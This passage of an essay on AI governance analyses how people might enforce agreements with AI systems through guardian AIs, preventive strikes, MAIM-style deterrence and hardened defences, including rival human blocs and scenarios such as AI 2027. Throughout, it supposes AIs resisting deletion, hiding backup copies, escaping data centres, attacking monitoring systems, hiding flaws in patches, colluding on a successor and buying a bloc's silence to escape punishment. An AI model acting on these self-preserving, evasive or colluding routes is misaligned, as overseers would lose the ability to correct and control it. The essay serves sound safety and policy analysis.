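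Guardians would know this too. Suppose they thought there was a 10 percent chance that a certain AI had always planned to attack. If a quarter of honest AIs in its position would attack out of fear, the chance of an attack rises to 32.5 percent. That is above the 20 percent threshold, so guardians that would have waited now have a reason to strike.

Instead of attacking, an honest AI might hide a backup of itself in case guardians deleted it by mistake, but that backup would look exactly like one made for an escape. The agreement could reduce this problem by letting a neutral party hold an archived copy, so that the AI would not need to hide one.

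The harm counted against a mistaken strike should therefore include the fear it causes. Suppose that each mistaken strike creates a 30 percent chance that another honest AI will attack, and that guardians stop 60 percent of those attacks. If a successful attack does 1,000 units of harm, this adds 120 to the expected harm of a mistake and raises the threshold for striking from 20 to 35 percent. If a successful attack does 100,000 units of harm, it adds 12,000 and raises the threshold from 0.25 to 23 percent. The 30 percent figure is invented, but the argument does not depend on it. Higher stakes increase both the danger of waiting and the danger of frightening AIs that would otherwise have kept the peace.

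### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States may soon have similar fears about each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would fear for its survival, whether the rival kept control of its AI or lost it, and would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If every leading power expects this, none can count on winning the race.

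The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by covertly interfering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and then physically attack data centres. It might eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the rival a chance to back down.

MAIM does not threaten retaliation, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects retaliation if it attacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and calls it preemption. Under the definitions used here, much of it would be prevention, because a project could be months away from producing anything dangerous.

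Critics doubt that states could see the danger clearly enough to act on it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal acknowledges. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

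MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects without stopping them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped AI development.

Another objection, from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the deterrence condition, K then equals P, so the required c is 1. Deterring a state that wanted superintelligence for its own sake would therefore require both detection and sabotage to be certain.

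Critics also fear that MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats an earlier warning that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. Mazarr would rather the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI projects and made themselves harder to attack.

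Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence even without a written doctrine, and that MAIM would at least give them a graduated series of limited steps and a reason to accept inspections. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI deterrence lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody retaliates or learns who the saboteur was.

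They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Hendrycks and Khoja do offer one fairly clear line, which is fully automated AI research, where AIs design their successors without people. They say that in most projections such research would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Even a state that kept racing might choose a safer method if it expected rivals to sabotage the most dangerous one.

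The first reply is fair, since abandoning the doctrine would not remove the motive for sabotage. But it does not address Arnold's or MIRI's objections, because an escalation ladder helps only if a state can tell when to escalate. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think the standoff stays stable only while states can see each other's projects and easily sabotage them. The projects' security would have to be weak enough for rival governments to get in but strong enough to keep terrorists out.

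In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He notes that the roles could be reversed, or that Russia could be the attacker.

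Researchers also disagree about what kind of game the race is. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, cooperation brings the most economic growth but both states end up sabotaging each other, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. The difference matters for guardians because good evidence of restraint can end a trust dilemma, such as the one the frightened AI faced in the earlier example. Evidence alone would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

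### What changes when a guardian threatens an AI?

Some objections to MAIM are weaker when guardians are enforcing an agreement with an AI, a case that none of the writing on MAIM discusses. The AI could accept inspections when it signed, while it was still weak, so guardians would not have to threaten it to get them. It would also have something to lose, so under the good bargain the required c is 0.40 instead of 1. Guardians might also be able to disable an AI inside their own country without risking nuclear war.

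A worse problem is that a finished AI, unlike a half-built one, might escape from its data centre. Delaying a rival's project by six months could give governments time to negotiate, but a strike on a finished AI that missed one copy in a hundred would leave behind an AI that knew people had tried to destroy it. The AI might also attack the guardians' monitoring systems first, as the attackers did in the network tests.

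Vague red lines may also work less well. Uncertainty about where a limit is can stop an AI from going right up to it. But an honest AI that doesn't know what guardians might mistake for an attack has reason to fear them however well it behaves. The agreement could avoid this by listing conduct that is always safe, such as running registered programs on declared chips, and being less exact about how guardians would respond to anything else.

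If guardians delete an AI that has kept its promises, people have broken the agreement. The two sides could agree at the start what evidence would allow guardians to act and what compensation people would owe after a mistake. The AI would then have accepted a known risk in return for the rest of the bargain. A purely preventive strike would be hard to justify this way, since few AIs would sign an agreement that let guardians delete them for becoming more capable.

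### Pivotal acts

The most extreme kind of first strike would stop every possible attacker at once. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that changes the world's long-term prospects so much that people are no longer in the same danger. A common example is a team that builds the first powerful AI and uses it to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, so that nobody else can build a dangerous one. Yudkowsky offered this example to illustrate how drastic such an act might have to be, not as a plan.

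The argument for a pivotal act is that a careful team may be only months ahead of careless ones. If any one of the careless teams could cause a catastrophe, the careful team would have to stop all of them, and governments might not act in time.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to building AI in order to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force. He argued that a team with this plan gives others a reason to fear it. Other companies and governments might speed up their own work, hide it or try to stop the team first. Members of the team might also struggle to trust one another while secretly preparing to impose their will on the world. Critch wanted many institutions to share the work of making the world safe, for example by using evidence of AI's dangers to win support for regulation.

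Critch's objection is close to Schelling's, because in both the plan creates some of the danger it is meant to remove. The objection is strongest when others can learn of the plan early and institutions still have time to act. It is weaker if a catastrophe is only weeks away, but a team that believed this would need very good evidence. Its members would also have strong motives to overestimate both the danger and their own judgement.

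A pivotal act by guardians would also destroy the AIs that had kept their agreements. Even an AI whose owners had no dangerous plans would lose its chips, so no signatory could protect itself by complying. By contrast, Yudkowsky's later proposal, published in *Time* magazine in 2023 and described by MIRI, was an international moratorium on advanced AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat could still start a war, but it is public and tied to a rule, so a country can avoid the airstrike by obeying.

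### Rules that could limit strikes

People could require guardians to meet a standard of evidence before striking, such as a power reading that matches an informant's report. Waiting for the second piece of evidence would delay the strike. A signatory AI that knew the standard might also advance in small steps and stay just below it, as critics of MAIM fear states would. Negotiators could make this harder by forbidding preparations for an attack, such as making undeclared copies or unrecorded network connections. Guardians could then respond to a breach that had already happened instead of guessing what the AI intended to do next.

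People could also insist on approving each strike. Suppose officials would reject 80 percent of proposed strikes on innocent AIs and none on guilty ones, and each minute of delay lowers the chance that a strike works by half a percentage point. With a 50 percent chance of guilt, and the original values of 100 units of harm for striking an innocent AI and 1,000 for failing to stop a guilty one, approval prevents an average of 40 units of harm from mistaken strikes. Each minute of delay adds an average of 2.5 units, so approval is worthwhile only if it takes less than 16 minutes.

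If the chance of guilt is only 20 percent, officials can usefully take up to 64 minutes, because there are more mistakes to prevent and fewer attacks in progress. But if each minute lowered the chance of success by five percentage points, officials would have less than two minutes in the first case and about six minutes in the second.

If people had authorised reversible steps beforehand, guardians could pause an AI without waiting for approval. They would stop its chips and save its state, then restart it if the alarm proved false. Suppose pausing an innocent AI does people 10 units of harm, and striking one still does 100. Suppose also that waiting stops 60 percent of attacks by guilty AIs, pausing stops 80 percent, and striking stops all of them. It is then best to wait when the chance of guilt is below about 5 percent, pause when it is between 5 and 31 percent, and strike when it is higher.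 Without the option to pause, it would be best to strike whenever the chance of guilt was above 20 percent.

A pause would also give an honest AI less to fear. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of deletion by mistake was enough to make the AI attack. If guardians paused it instead, and a mistaken pause lowered the value of its agreement from 60 to 50, keeping the agreement would be worth 58 on average, compared with 50 for attacking. People could make the agreement even safer by compensating the AI for its lost time and by requiring guardians to restart it after a fixed period unless officials extended the pause.

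Starting with a pause loses time if the AI is guilty. If the AI has copies in several places, pausing one would alert the others that guardians suspected it, and they could attack or scatter before guardians reached them. Guardians would therefore have to pause every known copy at once, and an AI preparing to escape could use the time they spent looking for other copies.

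## Could hardened defences do the job instead?

People could also protect themselves with hardened defences, which limit harm whoever the attacker is. An air filter removes a virus from a room whether an AI, a terrorist or a careless laboratory released it, and nobody has to identify the attacker or guess what it will do next. Guardians are useful only if they find the offender and can stop it, and they could delete an innocent AI by mistake.

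Hardened defences deter by denial alone, so an attacker that fails can keep trying until somebody catches it.

### What would people have to harden?

Software is the first thing to harden, because power, water and hospitals depend on it. Many programs run with all the permissions of the person who started them, so an AI that takes over a game on a laptop may also be able to read the owner's email. Capability-based security gives each program access only to the files and connections it needs, so the AI could reach little beyond the game's saved scores. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann) argues that engineers have known most of the techniques for securing computers since the 1960s and 1970s.

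Engineers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that software does what its specification says. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody thought to test. Peterson and colleagues' best example is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and also withstood a full simulated attack. But such a proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe, so a flaw in the chip could still let an attacker in. It also guarantees only what the specification says. If the specification lets any administrator open a dam's gates, an AI can flood a valley by deceiving one administrator.

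Formal verification is especially useful if an AI writes the software. A small, simple program can check the AI's proof, so people don't need to trust the AI, although they still have to trust the checker and the specification.

People could defend against disease by cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet lamps. They could also sequence the genetic material in air samples, which can reveal a virus that nobody has seen before. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they detect only known sequences.

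Backup food and power would limit the damage from an attack on infrastructure. According to Peterson and colleagues, a cyberattack could physically damage the US electric grid and leave several states without power for months, and the insurer Lloyd's put the possible cost as high as $1 trillion. Local generators could keep hospitals and water pumps running during the repairs. Stored food would also make blackmail harder, since a city with three months' supply can refuse a demand for much longer than one with three days' worth.

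To resist manipulation, an organisation could require several people to approve any dangerous action. If an AI had a 50 percent chance of persuading each of five people independently, it would have a 3 percent chance of persuading all five. But if its argument would persuade either all of them or none, the chance would still be 50 percent. The five should therefore have different jobs and different sources of information, and the AI should not be able to talk to them all.

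These measures are part of what policy researchers call societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread. Besides blocking attacks, societies can discourage harmful uses beforehand and repair damage afterwards. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack it failed to stop.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than technologies that help attackers. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes four categories of such technology, including protection from disease and physical infrastructure such as the Starlink satellite network.

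In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In its worse ending, a superintelligent AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objected that the AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine has cured cancer by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings.

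Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, fast warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. If each carrier of a disease would otherwise infect 15 people on average, that number would fall to 0.83, and outbreaks would die out.

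His factors are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on how widely people install the defences. If clean air reached only the places where half of all infections happen, each carrier would infect about 2.1 people and the outbreak would grow. If the air were clean everywhere but no test recognised the disease, each carrier would infect 2.5. Even then, the outbreak would spread much more slowly than one with no defences against it, leaving more time for vaccines and quarantine.

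Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with these defences, but he thinks the defences could still prevent one, because an AI in a powerful position would hesitate to launch an attack that might partly fail. Like other forms of deterrence, this would work better on a signatory AI with a good bargain than on a rogue AI.

The argument also holds only if the AI does not already control local police and other physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need defences. Buterin expects defenders to gain the advantage over hackers eventually, since developers could check their code with the best flaw-finding AI before releasing it, but he admits he is more optimistic than most security experts. He suggests that everyone should have a personal AI that runs on their own device and warns them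 about manipulation. A few small projects of this kind exist, such as a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He fears that a powerful AI could take over a central system of surveillance and enforcement and turn it against people. This is a serious objection to guardians, and it gets some support from the network tests in which attackers seized the defender's own monitoring program. But Buterin's plan still needs some loyal AI. A personal AI that warns its owner about manipulation is a guardian with a narrow job, and a disloyal one could manipulate its owner itself.

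Peterson and colleagues also distrust a single protector. They would have many owners run AIs with different aims, so that each AI limits what the others can do. This requires secure computers, because an AI that could hack all the others would face no limits.

### Why is hardening so difficult?

Few organisations use these techniques, although they are decades old. Peterson and colleagues blame the enormous cost of replacing the insecure software the world already runs on. A small company also gains little from strong security while attackers concentrate on bigger targets, and by the time it becomes a target, it can afford to manage the damage. Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually building secure systems inside existing ones, much as cities reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when owners renovate them. This is realistic but slow, and a disaster might not speed it up. They expect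 frightened organisations to spend more on familiar methods that don't work.

Human attackers have already beaten many of the barriers that might contain an AI. The Stuxnet worm reached computers that had no internet connection. Encryption doesn't help if an attacker talks an employee into giving away the password. A superintelligent AI might also use science that defenders don't know, and they can't design a filter for a weapon they haven't imagined.

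An AI could get its way without defeating all of humanity, for example by killing 1 percent of people, or about 80 million, and threatening the rest. To prevent that, people would have to secure existing weapons, water supplies, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars, starting while many leaders still doubted the danger.

These are good reasons not to rely on hardening against a superintelligence, but weaker reasons not to use it against AIs closer to human ability. Hardened defences also protect people from attackers that guardians might never encounter while enforcing an agreement, such as a criminal with an openly released model.

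### What did defenders achieve with early access to strong AI?

In 2026, two AI companies gave selected defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills so they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May, which MacRumors' *OpenAI's New Daybreak Platform Uses GPT-5.5 to Find Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) described as an answer to Glasswing. Neither company designed its programme to enforce agreements with AIs, but the repairs would also leave fewer flaws for a signatory AI to exploit if it tried to break into a computer.

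The companies' largest claims are hard to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within a month. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners can repair their own products quietly, so outsiders cannot count those repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed by June. The tool marked them automatically, so the total is weak evidence that serious flaws existed or that the repairs work.

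The evidence from Firefox is firmer because its maker, Mozilla, confirmed the repairs. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* cites Mozilla's statement that version 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI later found 81 more with its GPT-6 Cyber model. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Mozilla has fixed them, but Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) puts the number fixed at just over 60.

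Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla also fixed a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The contestants may have withdrawn for other reasons, but this one fix could have ruined several planned attacks.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. The table uses Anthropic's own counts. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

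| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, the number of reported flaws grew by 6.6 for every additional patch. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if nobody reported new ones. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and many were too recent for a fair test.

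*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629. KIberblick found that VulnCheck had used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Anthropic's figure is therefore a better measure of repairs, although it doesn't show how many users have installed them. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities.

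VulnCheck's count of attacks is also hard to interpret. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The flaws may not have been very dangerous, or defenders may have repaired them in time.

Many of the reports may be wrong. Security firms working with Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix, and excludes candidates that the firms didn't review. Some maintainers have asked for unreviewed reports, with worse results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers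 Few Fixes* (2026). He confirmed six others, all of low severity. Checking false reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only patched flaws, it understates the delay, since maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Anthropic said its customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

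Users then have to install the patch. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) reports an estimate by a manager at the software company Red Hat that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to fix a critical flaw. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand as saying that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. If both figures are roughly right, attackers have weeks to exploit a flaw after its patch is published.

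When OpenAI searched Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, its AI agents found flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30. Other agents then used 948 separate flaws to build working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The whole search cost about $1.2 million. After ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 and prepared patches for 43 more.

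The agents wrote a patch for every flaw, but security researchers reviewed each patch before sending it to the maintainers. This review is slow but necessary. In an early test, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and people found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. An untrustworthy AI could also hide a new flaw in a patch, or keep the most useful flaws it finds secret. A thief who stole the 948 attacks could use them against anyone who hadn't yet installed the patches.

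The balance may be improving for Linux. In November its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But Google's figures, also cited by ITPro, show that the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled during the year, and the number that attackers exploited rose similarly. The head start has therefore strengthened some well-staffed projects, but it hasn't yet made software in general a reliable barrier against a hostile AI.

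### How do the two approaches compare?

| | Guardian AIs | Hardened defences |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rises as the AIs they police grow stronger | High at first because there is so much to protect, followed by upkeep |
| Speed | Minutes to respond, once people trust and deploy them | Days or weeks for a software patch, years for buildings and power grids |
| Unknown attacks | May adapt, if they understand what is happening | Can stop a new attack that uses a protected route, but not one that goes around it |
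| Intrusiveness | High, because they have to watch AIs and perhaps people | Usually low, though strict access rights can get in the way of work |
| Dependence on trusted AI | Complete | Lower, especially where people can check the results |
| Harm when they fail | A disloyal guardian could attack the people it was supposed to protect | People lose the protection, and a shared flaw could expose everyone at once |

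Repairing software flaws is still expensive, even though finding them has become cheap. Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches, according to TechTarget. Air filters and backup generators also cost money in every building that needs them. But this spending has benefits even if no AI ever breaks an agreement, because clean air prevents flu and secure software stops ordinary criminals. Guardians would earn back less of their cost if no agreement were broken.

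The greatest advantage of hardened defences is that they add little danger when they fail. A room with a broken air filter is about as dangerous as it was without one, while a disloyal guardian could use its weapons, access and people's trust against them. The exception is a defence that everyone shares. If every power station ran the same verified software, and the proof of its security relied on a mistaken assumption about the hardware, one attack could work on all of them. Using several independent designs would reduce this risk but cost more to build and check.

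### What could they do together?

Hardened defences make guardians' work easier by reducing what a signatory AI can gain from a breach and by giving guardians more time to stop it. In the poor bargain from the earlier example, guardians must punish at least 90 percent of breaches. If hardening cut the value of a successful breach from 100 to 20, guardians would need to punish only half.

Suppose guardians have a 20 percent chance of noticing an attack in each hour, and can punish 90 percent of the attacks they notice. If the attack takes two hours, they punish it 32 percent of the time. If better security stretches it to ten hours, they punish it 80 percent of the time. That rate is still too low to deter an attack under the original poor bargain, but it is more than enough once hardening has also reduced the gain to 20. The extra time also makes waiting safer, so guardians have less reason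 to strike first.

But hardened defences can't enforce every part of an agreement. A stronger lock on the data centre won't recover 1,000 chips that an AI has already taken. If the AI promised to report the security flaws it knows of but doesn't, defenders may find some of them on their own, but they can't make it report the rest. People would still need a deposit they could confiscate, a payment they could withhold, or guardians able to recover what the AI took.

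Peterson and colleagues describe six ways to make another party act as requested: choose it carefully, inspect it, limit what it can do, explain the request clearly, reward cooperation and monitor the results. In an agreement with an AI, access rights limit what it can do, payments reward it for cooperating, and guardians inspect and monitor it. Each method can make up for weaknesses in the others. A strict computing limit might contain an AI that no longer cared about its payments, and monitoring might reveal that the AI had found a way around the limit.

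Strong defences, like strong guardians, could make an AI doubt that people will keep paying it. Filters and verified software are less threatening than guardians, since they can't attack the AI, but they still weaken its bargaining position. People could reassure it by putting the promised payments in escrow before they finish building the defences.

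## What if guardians serve rival states or factions?

An AI can be loyal to some people without being loyal to humanity. A guardian that follows its company's directors, for example, may help them cheat everyone else. Nobody has the authority to speak for all of humanity, so the practical test is whether a guardian applies an agreement the same way no matter who gains from a breach.

Suppose a signatory AI runs on 2,000 more chips than its quota allows and uses them to design aircraft engines for the country that hosts it. That country's guardian might excuse the breach as a counting error. It might keep the evidence secret, because sharing it would show rivals where the country's data centres are and how well its sensors work. Or it might treat another country's guardian as the real threat. A foreign guardian searching a network for hidden copies looks much like a foreign hacker, and officials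 often can't tell quickly who is behind an intrusion.

Private ownership may not make a guardian look neutral. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. These military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Foreign governments might see an American company's guardian in the same way.

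### How an AI could divide two human blocs

Suppose Bloc A holds 40 percent of all AI capability, Bloc B holds 30 percent, and a signatory AI holds the other 30 percent. Humans together hold 70 percent, but any two of the three outweigh the third, so the AI can escape punishment if either bloc takes its side.

The table applies the earlier contest formula with m at 1, so each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. The AI has the good bargain, under which guardians must detect and punish at least 40 percent of breaches. They detect 80 percent if the blocs share evidence and 60 percent if Bloc B withholds its evidence.

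| What Bloc B does | Strength against the AI's side | Chance of winning | Breaches punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps Bloc A | 70 against 30 | 70% | 56% |
| Stays out but shares evidence | 40 against 30 | 57% | 46% |
| Stays out and withholds evidence | 40 against 30 | 57% | 34% |
| Sides with the AI and withholds evidence | 40 against 60 | 40% | 24% |

Bloc B can make a breach worthwhile for the AI without fighting on its side, just by withholding what its sensors have recorded. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 60 to the AI, an unpunished breach is worth 100, and a punished breach is worth 0. With a 24 percent chance of punishment, a breach is worth 76 on average, so the AI would still gain if it paid Bloc B less than 16 for its silence. If the breach harmed only Bloc A, even a small payment might be enough.

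If the stronger side always won, Bloc A's extra ten points would give it no advantage in bargaining, because each party would need exactly one ally to win. No division of the spoils would be stable either. If the blocs agreed to split 100 units equally, the AI could offer Bloc B 60 and keep 40 for itself. Bloc A could then offer the AI 50 to change sides. Under any division, some pair receives at most two thirds of the total and could do better by joining forces and taking everything.

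Bloc B has one good reason to refuse an alliance with the AI. After the two had defeated Bloc A, Bloc B would be alone with an AI that might soon become more powerful than it and could not credibly promise to share power. But the AI might give Bloc B something valuable in advance, perhaps weapon designs, and Bloc B might already fear Bloc A more than it fears the AI.

Bloc B may also want the AI to survive as a counterweight. Bloc A would hold 57 percent of the remaining capability if guardians destroyed the AI's chips, and 70 percent if Bloc A kept them. Bloc B might therefore protect an AI it distrusted rather than face a stronger human rival alone.

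### What would the blocs have to promise each other?

| Commitment | What it would prevent | Why a bloc might abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| Make no separate deals with the AI | The AI buying protection | Bloc B would double its strength by gaining an ally |
| Send sensor data to both blocs at once | One bloc hiding a breach | The data may expose the bloc's own secrets |
| Respond together, whichever bloc the breach harms | One bloc standing aside | Fighting is expensive, and the other bloc may get most of the benefit |
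| Agree in advance how to divide confiscated chips | One bloc protecting the AI to preserve the balance | The bloc that reaches the chips first could keep them |

Each bloc would also have reason to leave if it expected the other to leave. If Bloc B thinks Bloc A is about to make a secret deal with the AI, Bloc B may hurry to make one first.

The blocs could back their promises with deposits. Suppose a secret deal with the AI would bring Bloc B 16, but Bloc B would get nothing and lose its deposit if Bloc A found out. If Bloc A discovers half of these deals, a deposit of 16 is just enough to cancel the expected gain. If it discovers only one in five, the deposit must be at least 64. A neutral country would have to hold the deposits, and it would need enough protection to refuse a bloc that demanded its money back.

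A fair division of confiscated chips could remove some of Bloc B's fear. If the blocs divided them in proportion to their existing strength, Bloc A would receive about 17 of the 30 points and Bloc B about 13. Punishing the AI would then leave the blocs' relative strength unchanged, although Bloc B would still lose a possible ally.

### Many AIs that obey different people

The example has only two human blocs. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) asks what would happen if many people had powerful AIs that obeyed them. The post does not discuss guardians or agreements with AIs, but the same question could apply to a world of rival guardians.

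Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from particular people, partly because this seems easier than giving an AI good values and partly because the people in charge like power. He doubts that the first AGI's owners would stop everyone else from building one. To do so, the owners would probably have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, which could fail or lead to nuclear war, and they might not dare to try. More and more people would therefore control AGIs that can improve themselves.

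Eventually, one owner might tell an AGI to hide, build factories underground or away from Earth, and return with weapons nobody could stop. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players. The first to attack without restraint would probably win.

The risk of an attempted takeover rises quickly with the number of owners. If each owner had an independent 1 percent chance per year of trying to take over, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be about 39 percent with five owners and 99 percent with fifty.

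Some commenters on the post argue that rivals would make an attack less likely. One observes that everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor, so more armed parties might mean stronger deterrence. In the example, fifty owners would be as safe as five if the extra rivals cut each owner's annual chance of attacking from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This is possible, but rivals could deter an attack only if they would notice it in time and still be able to respond. An AGI hiding underground is dangerous because its rivals might notice an attack too late or be unable to respond.

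Another commenter doubts that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. A third argues that highly capable AIs would warn their owners if treating the contest as winner-take-all was likely to end in disaster. These warnings could help cautious governments, but an owner who would rather gamble than share power could ignore them.

Another objection is that Herd's premises conflict. If the first attack wins, the owner of the first AGI could use it to stop all later ones. If stopping them is too hard, an early attacker could not keep its victory. Herd answers that an attack might succeed but be so bloody that responsible owners postpone it, so the worst person could be the first to attack.

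After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity might survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely without better ways to coordinate. He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will recognise the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely. Their AGI would enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. This plan depends on powerful people behaving as he hopes, and on governments left out of the first project believing its promises.

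### A treaty that serves neither side

Even if rival governments cooperate, their AIs may negotiate an agreement that benefits neither government. The AI Futures Project imagines this in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025 written as a forecast. In its worse ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both secretly misaligned. They propose a treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, running on tamper-evident chips. People celebrate the peace, but the two AIs have built the successor to serve a mixture of their own goals.

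In the scenario's better ending, the Chinese government's AI has betrayed it. The government discovers this only when its AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress protests.

The scenario shows that designing a successor jointly is no safeguard if each government relies on its own AI to check the design, though it is not evidence that AIs would behave this way. An American guardian and a Chinese one may both approve a design because they share an interest that neither government knows about. People would need a way to inspect the successor without relying on the systems that designed it, perhaps by having older, simpler AIs examine small parts of it.

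### Could rival guardians oversee each other?

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests using two peacekeeping AIs if the United States and China cannot trust a single one. The Chinese AI might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American AI oversaw the rest of the world. If guardians were arranged this way, a country could not rely on its own guardian to excuse a breach that benefited it. But the foreign guardian would be tempted to accuse an innocent AI whose work strengthened its country's rival.

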